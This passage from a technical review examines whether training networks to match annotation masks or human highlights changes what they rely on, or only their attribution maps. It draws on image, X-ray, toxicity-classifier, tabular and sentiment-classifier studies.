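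The Energy loss gave the highest EPG and the $L_1$ loss the highest intersection over union, so each score improved most under the loss that resembles it. With the Energy loss applied at the pixels on PASCAL VOC, one B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The network without biases reached an EPG of at most 62.3% and the standard network at most 55.8%, both with an F1 of about 69%. Guidance with boxes for just 1% of the training images, or 25 pictures, raised the B-cos network's EPG by up to 23.0 points and lowered F1 by only 0.3.

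The choice of loss also affected the maps. With the $L_1$ loss, they spread across the whole box, including any background inside it, while with the Energy loss they concentrated on parts of the object. If the maps are accurate, the network trained with the $L_1$ loss uses more of the background near the object. Rao and colleagues did not test this by editing the background.

### The same method at another depth

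They came closest to a held-out test when they guided a B-cos network at one depth and examined its attribution maps at another. Guiding the network at the final convolutional layer or at any of three intermediate layers also improved the maps at the pixels. The improvement was often nearly as large as from guiding at the pixels directly, and training was 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

Some of this transfer follows from arithmetic. Suppose cell $j$ of the deep layer contributes $c_j$ to the class score. The pixel map divides each $c_j$ among the pixels that feed the cell, so moving the deep contributions into the box also moves the pixel scores towards pixels that feed cells in the box. The transfer need not be complete, because a cell inside the box also receives information from outside the box. Pixel contributions of $+3$ and $-3$ can also sum to a deep contribution of zero, and the pixel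 map would still show the $+3$. The experiment suggests that these two effects are small in B-cos networks on photographs, but it does not show how the maps from a different attribution method would change.

Rao and colleagues also guided networks with Grad-CAM, but they scored those networks with Grad-CAM too. Their localisation scores therefore measure only the guided method, either at the guided depth or at another one. Comparing Grad-CAM with the other methods at the final layer would have added little. According to the paper's supplement, the maps at that layer are equivalent in the standard network and the one without biases, except that Grad-CAM removes negative values.

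### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues tested how guidance affects a network's behaviour using Waterbirds-100, a dataset of composite photographs of birds. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test images, half the birds of each type appear on the other background. They guided the networks with boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The networks had to name the type of bird in one setting and the background in the other, and the mask favoured the part of the image they had to name.

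Bird and background always match in training, so both settings have the same training labels and differ only in the mask. The unguided network is the same in both, and its two accuracies on any group of mismatched images add up to 100%. The accuracies therefore show how often a network followed the bird. The table gives this percentage for the Energy loss, calculated from the accuracies in the supplement. For networks guided towards the background, it is 100% minus the accuracy at naming the background.

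| Network and guided layer | Landbird on water: unguided | Guided to bird | Guided to background | Waterbird on land: unguided | Guided to bird | Guided to background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-cos, pixels | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| B-cos, final | 37.2 | 41.0 | 29.9 | 43.4 | 53.1 | 39.8 |
| No biases, pixels | 39.8 | 47.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 36.1 |
| No biases, final | 39.8 | 42.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
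| Standard, pixels | 39.6 | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| Standard, final | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |

In five of the six rows, the predictions shifted towards whichever region the mask favoured. With the B-cos network guided at the pixels, predictions matched the bird for 56.1% of waterbirds on land when the mask favoured the bird, and for 37.2% when it favoured the background. Since the two networks differ only in the mask, these are changes in reliance, but they are partial. When this network was guided towards the bird, its predictions still matched the background for about 60% of landbirds on water. Its accuracy over all test images rose only from 68.7% to 71.2%, while that of the standard network guided at the final layer rose from 70.8% to 78.1%.

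The standard network guided at the pixels is the exception. For waterbirds on land, opposite masks gave almost identical results. For landbirds on water, the difference was the reverse of what was expected, though the runs varied by several points. Based on their PASCAL VOC results, Rao and colleagues suggest that noisy pixel maps in such networks are hard to optimise. They give no localisation scores for the bird images, so it is unclear whether the maps moved to the bird without changing the network's behaviour or barely moved at all.

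Guidance at the final layer may work better in this network because it averages each final feature map before a linear layer. The cells' contributions then add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so a penalty on a cell's contribution acts directly on part of that score. The pixel-level penalty did slightly better on the decoy digits, but a small square in a corner is an easier target for it than a whole landscape.

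The evidence is stronger because Rao and colleagues did not use mismatched images for tuning. They used validation images in which bird and background always matched to decide when to stop training.

### Agar behind the leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a confounder that nobody had intended, unlike the one deliberately built into the bird images. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient gel. Some discs were healthy and others came from plants inoculated with a fungus that causes leaf spot. One network received ordinary colour images and another hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light from 380 to 1010 nanometres.

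The hyperspectral network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on each class), although about half the inoculated samples had no visible spots. For inoculated samples, its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under inoculated leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy leaves.

A plant biologist then marked everything except leaf tissue as irrelevant. Schramowski and colleagues retrained the networks with the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applied it to the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Afterwards, the hyperspectral network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted only leaf tissue, often the disease spots.

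The researchers used no held-out method in this experiment. Grad-CAM is computed from gradients at the same layer that the penalty constrained, so the two are closely related. They also chose the penalty weight by looking at the resulting maps, so they selected the network partly for its clean maps.

In a better check, the researchers replaced everything outside the leaf in the test images with a constant value in each wavelength band. This value was the average over either the non-leaf areas of the training images or the full images. The table gives the hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy in per cent.

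| Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Agar replaced by the non-leaf average | 81 | 87 |
| Agar replaced by the full-image average | 50 | 82 |

Without the penalty, replacing the agar lowered performance by 18 or 49 points, and in the second case the network did no better than guessing. With the penalty, the drop was 8 or 13 points. The penalty therefore substantially reduced the network's reliance on the agar but probably did not eliminate it, although the maps no longer showed the agar at all. Cells over the leaf can carry information from the surrounding agar. Some of the remaining drop may also come from the flat backgrounds, which look unlike anything in training.

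The colour network was harder to correct. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1000, and none gave acceptable maps in every run. The network they report scored 87%, down from 89%, and its maps still showed the background in some images. They did not run the replacement test on it.

The study applied the pixel-level penalty to a known flaw in PASCAL VOC, where many horse pictures carry a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. After training, input gradients no longer highlighted the tag. Accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%, but the drop is hard to interpret because the tag also helps on the test images. Here too, the study inspected the result only with the guided method, input gradients, and it reports no test with the tags erased or pasted onto pictures of other animals.

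An online experiment in the same study suggests why an explanation-specific change would matter in practice. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people the same sequence of predictions from a simulated classifier. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and a third saw ones that settled on a wrong rule. The third group trusted the classifier significantly less than the other two groups did.

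### X-rays read by three attribution methods

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, did use held-out methods on medical images. They built two sets of chest X-rays in which a confounder's correlation with the condition reverses between training and testing. In the first set, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. One collection of X-rays supplied 90% of the training images with the condition and another supplied the rest, and these proportions were swapped in the test images. The annotation mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly. In the second set, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks were boxes around the affected parts of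 the lungs.

One of their training methods, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. The other three do not constrain attributions. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for an image and for its shuffled copy. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two sets of activations apart, while the first network learns to make this harder.

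Viviano and colleagues then made maps with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which here blanks one square of a 15 by 15 grid at a time. For each map, they kept as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and calculated their intersection over union with the mask. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Pneumonia: AUC | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
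| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

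On the heart images, GradMask's effect transferred to both held-out methods. Overlap rose by 0.17 for input gradients and integrated gradients, and by 0.09 for occlusion. The occlusion result is the most informative because occlusion measures how the output changes when a patch is removed. The effect therefore extended beyond gradient methods, although it was about half as large for occlusion. A gradient penalty had also affected integrated gradients more than LIME on Decoy MNIST.

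On the pneumonia images, GradMask raised the overlap for input gradients from 0.10 to 0.17, while the overlap for occlusion stayed at 0.08. The AUC also rose, from 0.20 to 0.49, so the network's predictions changed too, although the maps alone would suggest a change specific to one explanation method. The uncorrected network's AUC was far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which shows that it followed the view. The guided network evidently followed the view less, but it was still not useful for detecting pneumonia.

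The overlap scores need a baseline. If a mask covers a share $m$ of the image, a random map overlaps with it by about $m/(2-m)$, which is 0.33 when the mask covers half the image and 0.05 when it covers a tenth. If the pneumonia boxes cover roughly a tenth, many of the pneumonia maps are hardly better than random, and small differences between their scores mean little.

Better maps and better generalisation were closely related on a synthetic set of small crosses with a planted box. On the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship across individual runs. ActDiff gave the highest AUC on pneumonia but lower overlap than no correction. On heart images without a confounder, GradMask also improved all three kinds of map, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

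The network trained with masking shows one reason for the mismatch. It never saw intact shapes outside the circle during training, yet it had the best AUC on the heart images and highlighted the area outside the circle about as much as the uncorrected network did. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters learned inside the circle can respond to similar shapes outside it. The occlusion maps suggest that this response affects the output. If so, the highlighting correctly shows that the network relies on the area outside the circle, but it doesn't show that the network learned the confounder there.

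The confounder may also lie inside the mask. The view of an X-ray changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders, and a penalty on the area outside the mask cannot remove its effect on the lungs. Viviano and colleagues therefore suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to a region of the image.

The tuning limits these results in two ways. Viviano and colleagues also tested the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but on both confounded sets the search selected the smallest weight it allowed, 0.0001. The resulting AUCs, 0.57 on hearts and 0.21 on pneumonia, are therefore weak evidence of what the penalty can do. The search also used validation images with the reversed confounder, which a practitioner may not have. When Viviano and colleagues gave the validation images the same confounder as the training images and fixed every penalty weight at 1, GradMask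 still improved the heart AUC from 0.64 to 0.74. On pneumonia, the AUC stayed at 0.37 with GradMask and fell to 0.33 with ActDiff.

### How the weight is chosen

Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments with garments on photographic backgrounds show how much tuning can affect the comparison between maps and behaviour. The team tried five weights from 0.05 to 1 for each training method. Even small weights shifted the guided gradient maps, and the effect levelled off at larger weights. The main results use the weight that gave the best accuracy with random decoys, so they describe networks chosen for their behaviour. When the team chose the weight by the maps instead, the maps improved more consistently, and the gradient constraints still improved them most. Selecting by one measure did not reliably improve the others, and it could change which training method looked most successful. Choosing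 the weight by eye from heatmaps, as in the leaf experiment, therefore favours good maps without ensuring a matching change in what the network relies on.

The improvement also depends on the plausibility score used. The guided maps gave the garment a larger share of the attribution and more often ranked its pixels above the background. A stricter score, the overlap between map and garment averaged over many thresholds, improved less. The maps shifted towards the garment but did not take on its shape. Results were similar overall for a pretrained vision transformer and the smaller ResNet18, but the transformer had less room for improvement because it relied less on the decoys before guidance.

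*CAMAL* (2026) found a similar imbalance when training a model's attention to match segmentation masks, which trace an object's outline. Attention became better aligned with the masks and more faithful to the model, but the gains in task performance were smaller and depended on the setting.

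## Constraints that use integrated gradients

Most of the experiments so far used integrated gradients to examine networks whose training had penalised something else. Two studies included it in the training loss. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) aimed to stop a classifier of online comments from treating words such as "gay" as signs of abuse. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) aimed to make different attribution methods produce similar attributions for a model, whatever features it used.

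### Identity words in a toxicity classifier

Liu and Avci trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked 9.7% of them as toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues had shown in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that imbalances in such data can bias a classifier against words that name a group of people. Liu and Avci's ordinary network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085.

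An identity word works much like a decoy here, except that nobody planted it and the test comments contain the same imbalance. Accuracy on those comments therefore can't show whether the network still relies on the word.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the integrated gradients score of word $i$ for the toxic class, summed over the numbers in the word's vector, and $t_i$ is its target. Identity words have a target of 0. Every other word has its own current score as its target, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

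The network was a small convolutional one that processed phrases of two to four words. Each score took 50 steps along the path from the baseline, which raised training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes. Liu and Avci set $\lambda$ to a million because that gave the best F1 on validation comments. With the penalty, the average score on the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000 for "gay" and from 0.085 to 0.000 for "homosexual".

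### Swapping one word in a fixed sentence

Liu and Avci measured behaviour with template sentences that Dixon and colleagues had written. Some are harmless ("Being ___ is wonderful") and some are toxic ("You are a moronic ___"). They filled the blank with each identity word in turn. This is a counterfactual test because only the identity word changes within each template, so any change in the output must come from that word.

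They summarised the results with two gaps in error rates. The false positive gap is $\sum_t |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t|$, where $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the share of harmless sentences that the network classifies as toxic and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the same share for sentences with identity word $t$. The false negative gap is the same sum for the share of toxic sentences that the network classifies as harmless. Both gaps are sums over words, so they can exceed 1. For example, a gap of 2.77 over fifty words would mean an average difference of 5.5 percentage points per word.

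| Training | False positive gap | False negative gap | AUC, templates | F1, Wikipedia comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.885 | 0.728 |
| Penalty on identity words | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.952 | 0.752 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.925 | 0.720 |
| More weight on comments with identity words | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| All identity words replaced by one token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.930 | 0.607 |

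The penalty almost closed both gaps without lowering F1 on real comments. "I am gay" now scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. This is strong evidence of lower reliance, and Liu and Avci did not use the templates to choose $\lambda$.

In the last row of the table, the replacement makes "I am gay" and "I am straight" the same input, so the gaps must be zero, but the network could still treat the shared token as a sign of toxicity. The gaps measure only whether it matters *which* identity word appears. Testing whether the presence of any identity word matters would require templates without one. Errors can also offset each other, since two words have equal error rates if the network misjudges each of them in one sentence, but not the same one.

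The word vectors suggest that the network did stop reacting to the presence of "gay". The words with the most similar vectors were mostly swear words in the ordinary network, but in the penalised network the closest was the padding token, which fills the empty positions after a short comment. The penalised network may therefore process the word almost as a blank.

A simplified model shows why integrated gradients is well suited to this test. Suppose the output is a sum of separate contributions, $f = \sum_i g_i(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the word at position $i$. The word's score is then $g_i(w_i) - g_i(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline. If "gay" and "straight" both score zero, both contribute as much as the baseline, so swapping them doesn't change the output. A zero gradient at each word doesn't guarantee this, because the output could follow a step function between them. Words in a real network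 interact, so the argument is only approximate, but the template results suggest that the output depended little on the choice of word even with these interactions.

Liu and Avci acknowledge that the network also disregards an identity word when the writer uses it as an insult. This drawback was small on these data. Among real comments with identity words, missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8% of the total, while wrongly flagged ones fell from 1.1% to 0.8%.

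The study reports attribution scores only from integrated gradients, so it shows a change in reliance but not whether LIME or input gradients would have shown it too. Input gradients might well have stayed large, because the penalty does not restrict the gradient at the vector for "gay". That gradient describes how the model's output changes at nearby vectors, most of which match no word.

They also used the penalty to raise scores, with a target of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words. With only 5% of the training data, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Accuracy improved greatly with 1% or 5% of the data, but with so few comments, a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word was even more accurate. The target is often impossible to meet, because the scores in a comment add up to the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1. Two listed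 words can therefore both reach 1 only if other words have negative scores.

### The same idea in a larger model

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tried a similar penalty on BERT, a transformer, using comments that mention black or white people. In each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for the other and measured how much the probability of the original prediction changed. The average change was 3.64 percentage points without a penalty and 2.98 or 2.90 with a penalty on integrated gradients, depending on the version. Accuracy fell by less than one point with the penalty.

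This effect is much weaker than Liu and Avci's. The reason is unclear because the model, the data, the scaling of the penalty and the measure all differ. Other training methods did better on the same task. A penalty on gradient times input reduced the average change to about 1.5 points. Adding copies of the training examples with the groups swapped, which doesn't constrain attributions, reduced it to 0.5 points, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

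Wang and colleagues also ran held-out methods on networks trained with various attribution penalties, to test whether scores on race words were still higher for the predictions that changed more under a swap. This relationship stayed about as strong as before for occlusion and for the overall size of the gradient or of gradient times input. It weakened substantially for attention methods, most of all when attention had been the guided method, and for integrated gradients when the guided method used gradients. A penalty can therefore make some methods worse at detecting the bias that remains while others still detect it. Similarity to the guided method does not fully predict which methods get worse, since the relationship weakened for integrated gradients but not for plain gradients.

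### The disagreement problem

Schwarzschild and colleagues started from a complaint by people who use attribution methods, that the methods disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 14 of 19 practitioners had encountered such disagreements at work. Half of them resolved the disagreements with a personal rule of thumb, and about a third had no way to resolve them.

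Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Nearly all the data scientists thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so the measures use only order and sign. Features are ranked by absolute score. The table applies the measures to two invented explanations of the same prediction, $(0.1, -0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$ and $(0.3, -0.5, -0.8, 0.1)$. The first four measures use only each method's top $k$ features, with $k = 2$ here.

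| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two full rankings | 0.6 |
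| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another. The agreement expected by chance also depends on the measure. Two random rankings put half of all pairs in the same order on average, so pairwise agreement is meaningful only above 50%. Krishna and colleagues often compared the top five of seven features, where two random lists share 71% of their entries on average and never less than 60%.

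On tabular data, input gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but input gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. This pattern held even for logistic regression, and it matches the difference in linear models between the weights and the weights multiplied by the feature values.

### Training two methods to agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues reward a network when input gradients and integrated gradients give similar scores. Their loss needs no annotation mask and no target for any feature. For attribution scores $E_1$ and $E_2$ from the two methods, it is

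$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big],$$

where $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the scores and $s$ is the Spearman correlation of their ranks. The published formula has a plus sign in front of $\lambda$. Read literally, it would train the two methods to disagree, but the accompanying text makes clear that the term should penalise disagreement. Ranks jump when two scores change places, so the training uses a smooth approximation to them.

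Most experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$, which puts most of the weight on ranks. The ranks don't depend on signs. If one method gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and the other $(-3, -2, -1)$, then $s = 1$ and $p = -1$, and the bracket is still 0.5.

The experiments used networks with three hidden layers and three datasets with six or seven features each: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. On the California Housing test data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods in the loss rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Seven features make 21 pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from ordering about 12 pairs alike, which is barely more than chance, to ordering between 16 and 17 alike. SmoothGrad is closely related to the input gradient, but LIME is not, so the constraint affected more than the two methods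 in the loss.

The starting value of 87% is surprisingly high, since Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods disagree strongly. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along the path, so they may have left out the multiplication by $x - x'$. If they did, the loss compares the slope at the input with the average slope along the path to it, and these are identical in a linear model.

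The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with a linear model for comparison.

| Dataset | Linear model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network beats the linear model. By that standard, the loss is most serious on California Housing, where the 1.7 points lost at $\lambda = 0.5$ are about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. With Pearson correlation alone at the same $\lambda$, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below that of the linear model.

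### Random features and straighter functions

Agreement would be useless if it came from every method's scores becoming meaningless. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in a method's top five. With random scores, this would happen in over 98% of cases. The table gives the percentages without and with the agreement term ($\lambda = 0.5$).

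| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Input gradients | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

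They conclude that the term does not corrupt the explanations, and the results support this for two of the datasets. On California Housing, however, five of the six methods picked random features more often, and SHAP did so more than twice as often. The test also covers only features that carry no information, so it cannot detect a problem with a feature that predicts the label in training but that the model should not use.

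Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the agreement term to make networks more linear, and it did. They took planes in the input space, each through three test points, and fitted a linear function to the network's logits on each plane. The average fitting error fell as $\lambda$ rose. They then trained networks without the agreement term but with increasing weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The error fell by a similar amount, but agreement hardly improved. They infer that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement.

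Some of the apparent gain in linearity may come from smaller logits, which weight decay tends to produce. Halving every logit halves the error of the linear fit without changing the ranking of features by gradient. Even in a perfectly linear model, attributions based on weights still differ from those based on weighted feature values.

### Agreement is a different goal from lower reliance

Unlike Liu and Avci's loss, the agreement term does not specify which features should not matter, so a network can satisfy it fully while relying on a decoy. For example, in $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient and the average gradient along the path are both $(w_1, w_2)$, so they agree perfectly even if $w_1 = 0$ and the whole prediction comes from the decoy $x_2$.

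The term can favour the decoy. For example, let $f = x_1^2 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ is the genuine feature and $x_2$ is the decoy. At $x_1 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is $(6, 4)$ and the average gradient is $(3, 4)$, so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. A network that drops $x_1$ and keeps only $4x_2$ removes the disagreement. Whenever the genuine feature has a curved effect and the decoy has a linear one, rewarding agreement favours the decoy during training, and only the task loss counteracts this. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting disease from poultry recordings, similarly warns that constant background artefacts can produce high agreement between methods and so look trustworthy.

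Agreement can also rise when the loss contains no attribution scores. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, 2022) trained text classifiers with a loss term called tying, which keeps the network's internal vector at each position close to the vector of the word there. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average Pearson correlation between integrated gradients and three related methods rose from 0.28 to 0.60 in a small transformer, while F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Tying does not specify which words should matter, so the higher agreement is no reason to think the classifier relied on better ones.

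Jukić and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of error because, they argue, a single trained model can have only one true ranking of its features. They admit that judging methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can verify. The idea of a single true ranking is also doubtful, because $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has two defensible attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of explanations. Tests that all aim to check whether an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour can still give different results, because that aim leaves several choices open.

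## Sentiment classifiers trained to match human highlights

Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative, rewarding attribution scores that matched people's highlights. They constrained one attribution method at a time and used several others to find out what had changed in the model, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues put two methods into one loss. Some earlier studies of training with highlights had found better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text and concluded that the models did better because they relied more on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether reliance had increased and whether it explained the better accuracy.

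### The classifier and its highlights

The model is BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pretrained transformer that can process long texts. The training data, from SST-2, are 6,920 short passages from film reviews, averaging about 25 tokens. People rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and a simple procedure turns those ratings into highlighted words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that the highlights cover 46% of a passage's tokens on average.

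Ferreira and colleagues guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input, and trained each version from 15 random seeds. They used ALTI and DecompX only as held-out methods. They tested outside the training domain on long film reviews from two collections (Movies and IMDB), Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses. Only Movies came with highlights, but the team added them to 50 short Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's suggestions by hand.

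The main plausibility score is the probability, as a percentage, that a random highlighted token receives a higher attribution than a random unhighlighted one. A method whose attributions are unrelated to the highlights scores 50.

### Guiding the last layer's attention

Joint training adds the explanation loss to the classification loss, here with a weight $\lambda$ of 1. The table gives average plausibility scores on SST-2's development set, which was not used to fit the parameters.

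| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Gradient times input guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised attention's score from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX's score barely changed. A second version of DecompX, which also includes the final classifier, went from 58.5 to 58.4. Looking only at attention would have suggested that the network had learned to use the right words.

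In layer-by-layer scores, the guided network's attention matched the highlights much better in the last layer, while the layers below it scored about the same as without guidance. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training satisfied the loss by changing attention in the one layer where the loss was applied, without changing which words the network used.

A transformer has at least two ways to do this, one of which is to move information between positions in the lower layers. Suppose a passage has two words, "superb" (highlighted) and "plot", and a lower layer has moved each word's information to the other's position. If the special token then puts 0.9 of its attention on the first position and 0.1 on the second, top-layer attention assigns 0.9 to "superb", but tracing the information through both layers assigns it 0.1.

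The other way is simpler. Each layer adds its input to its output, so the special token's vector also reaches the classifier directly. If that vector already contains the evidence by the second-to-last layer, the last layer's attention weights have little effect on the prediction, and training can make them match the highlights without changing it much.

The form of the loss made this easier still. When guiding top-layer attention, Ferreira and colleagues multiplied the weights by 100 and applied a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. If ten highlighted words each receive 0.07 of the attention and fifteen other words each receive 0.02, the others get 30% in total. After the rescaling, each highlighted word counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as each of the others, whose total share falls to 1%. A fairly small change in the actual weights can therefore satisfy the loss.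 They don't describe this step for rollout, so the two guided methods differ in more than the number of layers they cover.

Rollout's unchanged score of 27.9 is weaker evidence than the other held-out methods' scores, because rollout barely changes when only the last layer does. After many layers of mixing, the rows of its matrix product tend to become similar. If every row of the product of the lower layers is $(0.3, 0.7)$, any weighted average of those rows is also $(0.3, 0.7)$, whatever the last layer's attention is. Consistent with this, training on the attention loss alone raised top-layer attention's score to 89.0 but rollout's only to 29.6.

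ALTI did change, by 5.5 points, about twice the spread between seeds. Ferreira and colleagues call this small. The change is too consistent to be chance, but it may also come from the last layer, since ALTI combines separate scores for each layer. DecompX does not combine scores this way and showed no change, which supports Ferreira and colleagues' reading.

### Why the other two losses barely fell

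Guiding rollout or gradient times input raised even the guided scores by only 0.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. To test whether a better match was possible, the team trained networks on the explanation loss alone, with no classification objective. The table compares the explanation losses on the development set. The last row comes from the constrained training described below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input |
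| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation loss alone | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.349 |
| Joint training | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.432 |
| Constrained training | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.358 |

Joint training left the rollout loss at 0.064, about twice the attainable 0.033, probably because closing that gap would lower the total loss by only 0.031 with $\lambda = 1$. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 5%, the classification loss for that review is about 3.0, so one more such mistake per hundred reviews would cancel the benefit. Matching the highlights through rollout seems to raise the classification loss by at least that much, because it changes how every layer passes information along, whereas the last layer's attention can change with almost no effect on classification.

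The way Ferreira and colleagues chose $\lambda$ added to this. They tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the value with the lowest classification loss. When they raised $\lambda$ as far as 100, all the explanation losses approached their attainable values and the classification loss rose, though less for attention than for rollout. They take this as evidence against the idea that the two losses help each other.

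With gradient times input, the highlighted words cannot all reach their target score of 1, because the scores are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If eleven words are highlighted, an even split gives each a score of at most $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$. In a passage of 25 tokens, the average error is then about 0.31, close to the 0.349 that the networks reached when they had nothing else to learn.

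### Forcing the explanation loss down

The second set of experiments treats a close match as a requirement:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

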